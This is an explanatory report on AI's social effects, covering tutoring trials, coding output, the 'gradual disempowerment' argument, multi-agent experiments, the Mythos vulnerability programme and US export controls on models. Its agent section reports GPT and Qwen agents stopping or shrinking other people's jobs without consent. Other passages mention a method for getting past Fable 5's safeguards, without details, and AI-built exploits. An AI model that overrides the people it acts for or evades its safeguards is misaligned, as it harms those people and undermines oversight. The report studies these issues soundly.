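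*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics were assigned to practise on Khan Academy, an educational website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

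Low use is common. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of a reading platform in which nearly half the children who worked without a human helper never used it, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year. Good human tutoring raises scores by around 0.3 SD but often costs several thousand dollars. If tutoring costs $3,000 per student, the software delivered about 40 times as much learning per dollar. A school that can't afford tutors might reasonably buy the software, though probably for its structured practice rather than its AI.

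The third trial seemed to show harm. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 University of Maryland students taught by 30 instructors. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost had asked for the test before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students, and that 15 of the instructors received it. Their students' grades were 0.37 SD lower in comparisons between sections of the same course and 0.29 SD lower overall, though chance could more easily explain the overall figure. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

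This result is hard to attribute to the tutor because so few students used it. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever tried it, and 40 percent of those had a single session. If the overall loss of 0.29 SD came entirely from the students who used it, they would have lost an average of 1.9 SD each (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to drop an average student almost to the bottom of the class. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do that. The instructors may have taught differently because they knew the tutor was there, or the two groups of 15 instructors may have differed anyway in how they taught and graded.

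*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a better result from a larger group of universities. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, and students mostly sat supervised exams on paper. Learning rose by 0.32 SD, with a range from 0.06 to 0.59. Together with the Sierra Leone results, this suggests that AI helps most when a teacher decides what it is for. Students have gained much less when they were given an account without guidance.

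### More code, but not more users

Programmers have taken up AI faster than almost any other profession. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 of them on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two produced afterwards.

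Programmers using the full range of AI tools, including agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that people can install). In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

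The researchers' explanation is that people remain a bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and persuade others to use it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version with one stage of work shows how strong this effect is. Let A be the AI's output and H the human effort, and give them equal weight. Finished output is then

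((A^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3).

When A and H are both 1, output is 1. If A rises 180 percent to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even with an unlimited supply of AI code, output could not exceed 1.26.

The study was not randomised, and people may adopt AI just as they start an ambitious project, though the researchers checked for that in several ways. They also could not see software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger. Being able to build more increases an individual programmer's agency. But the public's time and attention did not grow with the supply of apps, so much of the extra work reached nobody.

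### Why institutions might stop needing people

Better tutoring and faster programming would not protect people from a loss of influence over the institutions around them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that such a loss could happen without a coup, a rebellious AI or any sudden event. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
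2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. Even dictators have paid for schools because they needed educated workers.
3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes this need. Companies and agencies that insist on keeping people in charge lose to those that do not. Strikes lose their force, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.
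4. Some systems already reward harmful things, such as addictive entertainment. AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss in one place makes the others worse. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law, and the new law can increase its profits.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they have no way to recover that power.

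Public accounts show the dependence in the second step. In 2024, income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of US federal revenue, and corporate taxes about 11 percent. Most of people's taxed income was pay for work, though some came from investments.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from an extreme one, in which they struggle to get food and energy. The milder outcome would be harder to notice because growth would be fast and most people would feel better off. It could also happen with wide access to AI, since everyone could have a superb assistant while companies and governments had less and less reason to care what people wanted.

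Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in their 2025 essays *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on whoever owns it. They put more weight than Kulveit and colleagues on the motives of powerful people, and they favour distribution. They want to spread AI that makes ordinary workers more valuable, ideally AI that its users control, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the wealth from AI arrives.

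### Reasons to doubt it

Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a healthy democracy. It already had strong institutions, and it put the money into a public fund that elected politicians oversee. The resource curse is evidently a tendency that countries can resist. This weakens Drago and Laine's prediction but equally supports their case for acting early.

Pensioners are a harder case for both arguments. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have children who work and pay taxes, and most voters expect to grow old. No country has tried to sustain a democracy in which almost nobody's work mattered.

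*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the assumption in these scenarios that technology advances without interruption while people lose their power. AI needs chip factories, electricity and enforceable contracts, and a society that failed badly enough to starve its members might not be able to keep building it. The objection counts much more against the extreme outcome than against the milder one, in which the economy flourishes.

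The best evidence against the third step comes from programming. It is among the most heavily automated professions, yet human effort still limits how much software reaches the public. As long as that is true, employers have a reason to keep paying people. But the estimate covers tools from 2022 to 2026. If later agents can also review code and choose what to build, the limit could disappear, perhaps quickly.

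### When everyone has their own agent

One reply to the disempowerment argument is that AI could represent people instead of replacing them. If each citizen had a capable agent, it could read the small print, complain to the council and bargain with the landlord's agent. Early experiments show some of the difficulties.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of people who had to share something scarce. In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Either a single agent served everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5. For the budget and the release queue, they are the value achieved as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, they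 are the share of cases in which the urgent patient was seen on time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

| What the group shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent, in groups of four or eight |
| Queue for releasing code | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

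Separate agents did worse partly because none of them took charge. When groups sharing the budget grew from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between four and seven times per run. The group usually scored higher when they did, but total output doesn't reflect the loss to a person whose job was stopped.

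The fixes suggest that the groups had lacked a shared set of rules rather than centralised control. At the clinic, the researchers gave every agent firmer instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call. For the budget, they added a leader that directed the other agents, though in one version it could only give advice. Each person kept a separate agent throughout.

The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of real politics, which is disagreement about whose needs come first. In the computing case, the researchers had decided in advance how much each job was worth, so the agents had a right answer to find. In a real town, whoever wrote the leader's instructions would have settled that disagreement for the residents.

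Agents built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked 50 GPT agents to choose between two roads. When they added a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, though less completely.

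In a mixed group of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the empty road. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. People who had delegated the choice to an agent would have been worse off than those who chose for themselves, and might never have known it. This is a risk when a billion people rely on a few suppliers. More varied models, including open ones that people have altered, might spread the traffic better, although agents that read the same forecast could still react alike.

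*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three gaps: whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. Free assistants narrow the first gap, but OpenAI's faster settings and $500 plan widen the other two between people who can pay for them and people who can't. Unlike ordinary tools, agents may deal directly with each other, so a small difference in quality can decide who gets the better price. The paper cites experiments in which stronger corporate agents consistently exploited weaker ones acting for consumers.

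*Agentic Inequality* also describes how agents could help. A free AI agent that filled in forms and claimed benefits would most help people who cannot afford an adviser. For many tasks, a cheap agent may soon be good enough that paying more would gain little. That is less likely in a lawsuit or a negotiation, where one side's advantage is the other's loss. The paper analyzes possibilities and contains no measurements of its own, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

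### Adverts and public meetings

Elections show who has used AI to seek political power so far. By one count, which Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 and credited to Poynter, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in that month's American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 percent of the adverts. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies campaign advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose its use.

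The sum is under 2 percent of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected for all political advertising that cycle, and it includes harmless uses, such as replacing stock footage. Almost anyone can now make a convincing video for a few dollars, but showing it to millions of voters is still expensive, so people who can afford airtime keep their advantage. Developers of new apps faced much the same problem.

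In experiments during the 2024 presidential race, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for campaign adverts. The participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to talk about politics. Even so, a company that quietly tilted an assistant with a billion users could reach far more voters than any campaign, without having to buy an audience, and outsiders would struggle to detect the tilt.

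AI has also helped groups reach decisions, which is the most direct evidence here about collective agency. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the group and predicted how each member would rank them. It then showed members the statement likely to rank highest, collected their criticisms and wrote a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That preference is modest, but one system can serve thousands of groups at once, and trained mediators are scarce.

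Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar outside the laboratory. In early 2025 local leaders invited residents to suggest what the area should do over the next 25 years and to vote on each other's ideas online. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast about a million votes, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. The participants were volunteers, so they may not have been typical of the town. The county's elected officials kept the power to decide which ideas to carry out.

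## Mythos and the search for software flaws, 2026

OpenAI and Google each reached a billion people by letting almost anyone sign up, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not offer to the public. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the company argued that attackers could exploit the model if it were released broadly. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

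### Finding a flaw is only the start

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. Attackers and defenders look for the same mistakes and can use the same tools. After finding one, a defender has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, publish it as an update or "patch", and get everyone who runs the program to install it. An attacker has to write an exploit, a working method of abusing the flaw, and find one machine where the flaw is still open. Corsi and colleagues make the same point about AI in general, that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than defending against every possible attack.

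A patch can help attackers, because when an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, so users have less time to update. People who install patches late may therefore be in more danger just after a fix is published than before.

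### When more searching helps defenders

AI makes searching cheaper for both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out who gains when attackers and defenders search harder by the same amount. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. On average the attacker is left with

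A × (N − D) / N.

For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Open flaws the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | about 1 |

When both sides put little effort into searching, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws the defender has missed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has found so many that the attacker's discoveries become less and less useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front and large ones can fill it.

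In the last row, where both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, there is still a 99 percent chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed, and one flaw may be enough for an attack. But many attacks link several flaws together, which gets harder as flaws become scarce.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might make them overlap more, which would favour the defender. If both sides' tools found the same 50 flaws and the defender fixed them all, the attacker would have none left. There is some sign of this overlap in the reports sent to curl, a program for transferring data that has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, lists duplicate reports as a problem in his conference slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), and attributes them to several people running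 the same tools.

A more doubtful assumption is that finding a flaw is enough to close it. Suppose each side finds 90 flaws, but the defender has so far fixed only 14 percent of its own, or about 13. The attacker is then left with about 79 usable flaws instead of 9. Fourteen percent is roughly the share of serious open-source flaws that maintainers had patched when Anthropic first published results from Glasswing.

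### Who got the model

The founding partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. All of these are American, and Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic. Anthropic started with such organisations because billions of people depend on their software, so one repair can protect people who have no access to the model. For example, Firefox users benefit when Mozilla fixes a flaw in the browser.

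On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Hospitals and water companies often run old, specialised software that patches from Microsoft or Apple don't fix, so they had good reason to want earlier access.

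### Thousands of flaws, few patches

The partners found flaws much faster than before. In about a month, they found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

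Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 reports. About 91 percent of the checked reports described real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest were equally reliable, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

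One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. A strong cipher does not protect against this kind of mistake in the software around it.

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic's public dashboard, which counts flaws of every severity, showed that 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed across 281 projects had been patched, or 6 percent. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

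The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose textbook Phil Karn had tried to export on a floppy disk, found this suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the search but wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The industry usually waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing them. Many of the reports were also recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches that were released without an announcement. But it accepted that the number was also low because maintainers were already overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

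Companies that repaired their own code didn't have to send a report to a volunteer and wait for a reply, and they were faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### How large the advance was

Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) examined the two claims separately.

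To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who argued that the two models were equally good at hacking were often relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

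The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement, mainly in simulated attacks that require many steps. But Quinn reported that the British testers could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The tests used simulated networks without alert staff, which are easier targets than a bank.

The evidence about finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, newly published serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the increase may have come from extra searching, because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

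AI scanning produced very different results in two open-source projects. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it worked much better than the AI tools his project already used. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing other software, writes under the pseudonym pancake (2026) in *Myths in R2Land* that OpenAI's rival programme had already helped to find and fix bugs early in the year. Anthropic's scanner then sent 372 reports that autumn, and the maintainer spotted no false alarms among them.

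The difference probably has a lot to do with how closely people had already examined the code. One person has maintained most of radare2's million-plus lines as a hobby, while curl has had years of outside audits. If that explains the difference, the model may mainly help programs that few people have examined closely, which are also the least likely to have staff who can fix the flaws it finds.

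Epoch concluded that Mythos's clearest advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Building an exploit helps the model do both, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. This saves defenders a lot of time, but one of the most useful defensive skills therefore depends on the ability to build exploits, which is the skill attackers most want.

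### The burden on maintainers

According to Stenberg's slides, curl for a time received many confident, polite AI-generated reports about bugs that didn't exist. To discourage them, the project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. Later reports were mostly competent, but many described ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Checking each one still took hours or days, and better reports could take longer to assess. Confirmed flaws were usually quick to fix.

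Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. The company has a commercial interest in making raw scans look wasteful, but even at five minutes per finding, checking would cost over 60 times as much as the scan.

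Money makes a large difference in fixing flaws. Firefox's 271 fixes took more than 100 developers about two months, according to pancake. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. The maintainer of radare2 received 372 reports in one email. Their employer let them spend a couple of weeks on the problem, and with help from several AI models they fixed about 200 in four days. A volunteer whose employer had no interest in the project could not have matched that rate.

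The reports came with proposed patches, which often needed more work. Some fixed a symptom but not its cause, or ignored a deliberate choice in the program's design. Others left similar bugs in nearby code. The maintainer searched for those similar bugs and turned 372 reports into about 1,500 findings, including duplicates. AI can speed up repair as well as discovery, but someone who understands the program still has to choose the repair.

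Maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). The companies that produce the reports have started to do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Checking findings first helps more than sending everything at once, though six projects are a tiny fraction of the open-source software in use.

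### Attacks and broken updates

By 13 November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026, over double the total for 2025. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. These figures don't suggest that attackers were using most of the flaws AI had uncovered. But victims may not notice or disclose an attack, and the count doesn't distinguish attacks that used AI from those that didn't. A small share of flaws can also still do a lot of harm, since a single flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of organisations.

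Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official and now a partner at a venture capital firm, thinks AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. She also said that patching on a large scale can cause problems. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Operators often install emergency patches on important systems within hours, before anyone has fully tested them.

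American officials blamed patching for at least one serious failure. On 17 November an NSA network that carries classified messages stopped working. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that agencies had been installing patches after AI helped find flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and that some systems did "not come back up". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that the NSA spoke only of scheduled routine maintenance. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said more generally that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption.

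Defenders who spend a month testing a patch give attackers a month to use the flaw, but installing it overnight may shut down the defenders' own network. Attackers don't have the same worry about breaking the target's computer.

### How long the head start lasts

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users. Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. An American export order disrupted both releases later that month.

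Nine weeks is shorter than the 90 days that the industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw. Defenders kept an advantage for as long as Fable 5's safeguards worked, but that depended on Anthropic's judgement that they were ready, and Anthropic would earn money from the release. A week before the release, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards, though it may have finished them in that week.

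Other companies' models also limit the head start. On 2 June Anthropic expected many rivals to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Open models tend to trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and in April Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models followed the trend at their usual distance, they would match Mythos between March and June 2027. After that, nobody could restrict the capability to defenders, and safeguards on Fable 5 would stop only people who didn't know about the alternatives.

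A delay of this length helps only if defenders use it to install patches. For Firefox, which updates itself on most computers, a few months is plenty. An industrial controller that its owner updates once every few years will probably be just as exposed after the delay as before it.

### Who should have access

Anthropic makes the best case for wider access. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, Glasswing's members, about 200 in all, would be one in 500 of them. The rest depend on a member using the same software and sharing the repair. Wider access would also let outsiders test the company's claims. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful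 model that others could not evaluate.

The case for narrower access rests partly on the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. If older models could already find many flaws, then keeping Mythos from most defenders hurt them less than it seemed, while releasing it would have made attackers much better at exploiting flaws. Each new member also adds a place where a criminal might steal access. If each member had an independent 1 percent chance of such a breach in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 40 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200. The risk is smaller than with open weights, because Anthropic can cut off a stolen account, but it is still a reason to add members carefully, particularly when maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws they already know about.

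A defender who wants proof that a flaw is real has to ask a model for much the same thing as an attacker would. This makes it difficult to let everyone find flaws while reserving exploitation for a few. Anthropic says this is why precise safeguards are so hard to build.

In October the company tried another approach, a free scanner that runs Mythos and other Claude models on open-source projects and privately sends the maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The maintainer of radare2 had an AI agent fill in the application and received the results two weeks later. The scanner shares the benefits far more widely than Glasswing without letting anyone else direct the model. Maintainers gain useful information, but they don't control who gets it next because Anthropic still approves each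 project.

The programme also left Anthropic, on 22 May, with 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, and thousands of possible ones that nobody had checked. A thief who copied that list would have a single store of ways into many different systems, which is close to what opponents of key escrow had feared. Holding the reports back may have been kinder to exhausted maintainers, but the programs' users had no say in the decision.

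No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and its choice to do so probably protected many people. Anthropic was also free to decide which hospitals, banks and countries got access first. Its announcements give general criteria but describe no way for rejected organisations to appeal. The American government took part in discussions about expanding Glasswing, which gave elected officials some influence, though the public could not see how much.

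A public body could keep the list instead, with published criteria and a right of appeal. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges policymakers to treat AI hacking as an urgent national security risk. But governments exploit flaws as well as repair them. The American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant used four Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about. An intelligence agency in charge of the list would sometimes have reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

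## Export controls on AI models, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 the US government took over that decision for the company's next two models. It used export law, as it had against encryption software in the 1990s. Officials had first tried to apply that law to AI models in January 2025, with a rule that covered chips and weights but not hosted access.

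### A licence for secret weights

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before leaving office. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the framework required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and certain unpublished model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the weights in a new category, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is about 17 times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to reach the threshold.

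Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that someone who obtains secret weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, alter it, or study it to build a competitor. Anyone can use published weights in the same ways, but BIS exempted them because the benefits of publishing without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had studied open weights in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so some closed models would have become exempt each time a stronger open model was released.

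Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in India, but not to publish them worldwide. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic for this reason. That goes too far, because a company that makes its money from a secret model does not want to publish it. The rule would still have affected such a company whenever it wanted to store a copy abroad, where thieves or a foreign government might get at it.

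Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised to rescind and replace it.

A year later the rule was still on the books. Congress's auditors at GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that BIS had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. They also concluded that the announcement counted as a rule, so the department should have sent it to Congress, where members could have voted to reject it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the announcement still faced some risk. BIS planned to repeal the rule formally by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*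 (2026).

The Biden administration had not consulted much either, because it issued the framework as an interim rule that took effect before the public could comment. But anyone could read the framework and plan for it, which nobody could do with the controls that followed.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved defenders on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to show the government their strongest models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

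Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, called officials on Thursday evening about a report by its own researchers. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model's hacking skills for attacks.

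Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access to Fable 5.

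Lutnick's order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, since an internet address shows only a rough location. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, while Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, since it made every customer feel the order's effects, but the company could hardly have checked its users' nationality in one evening.

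Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given only verbal evidence and that the weakness was narrow. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

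The company later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the most serious result in Amazon's report. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick had no power to withdraw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

The government had a better argument than those tests suggest. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. If one method gets past the safeguards of a very capable model, another may get further, and the harm would then be greater than with a weaker model. Someone familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the problem. Anthropic was judging the weakness that Amazon had found,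 while officials were worried about the next one, so repeating Amazon's tests on other models could not settle the disagreement.

### The terms of the settlement

The government backed down in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

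By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic made four promises to the government:

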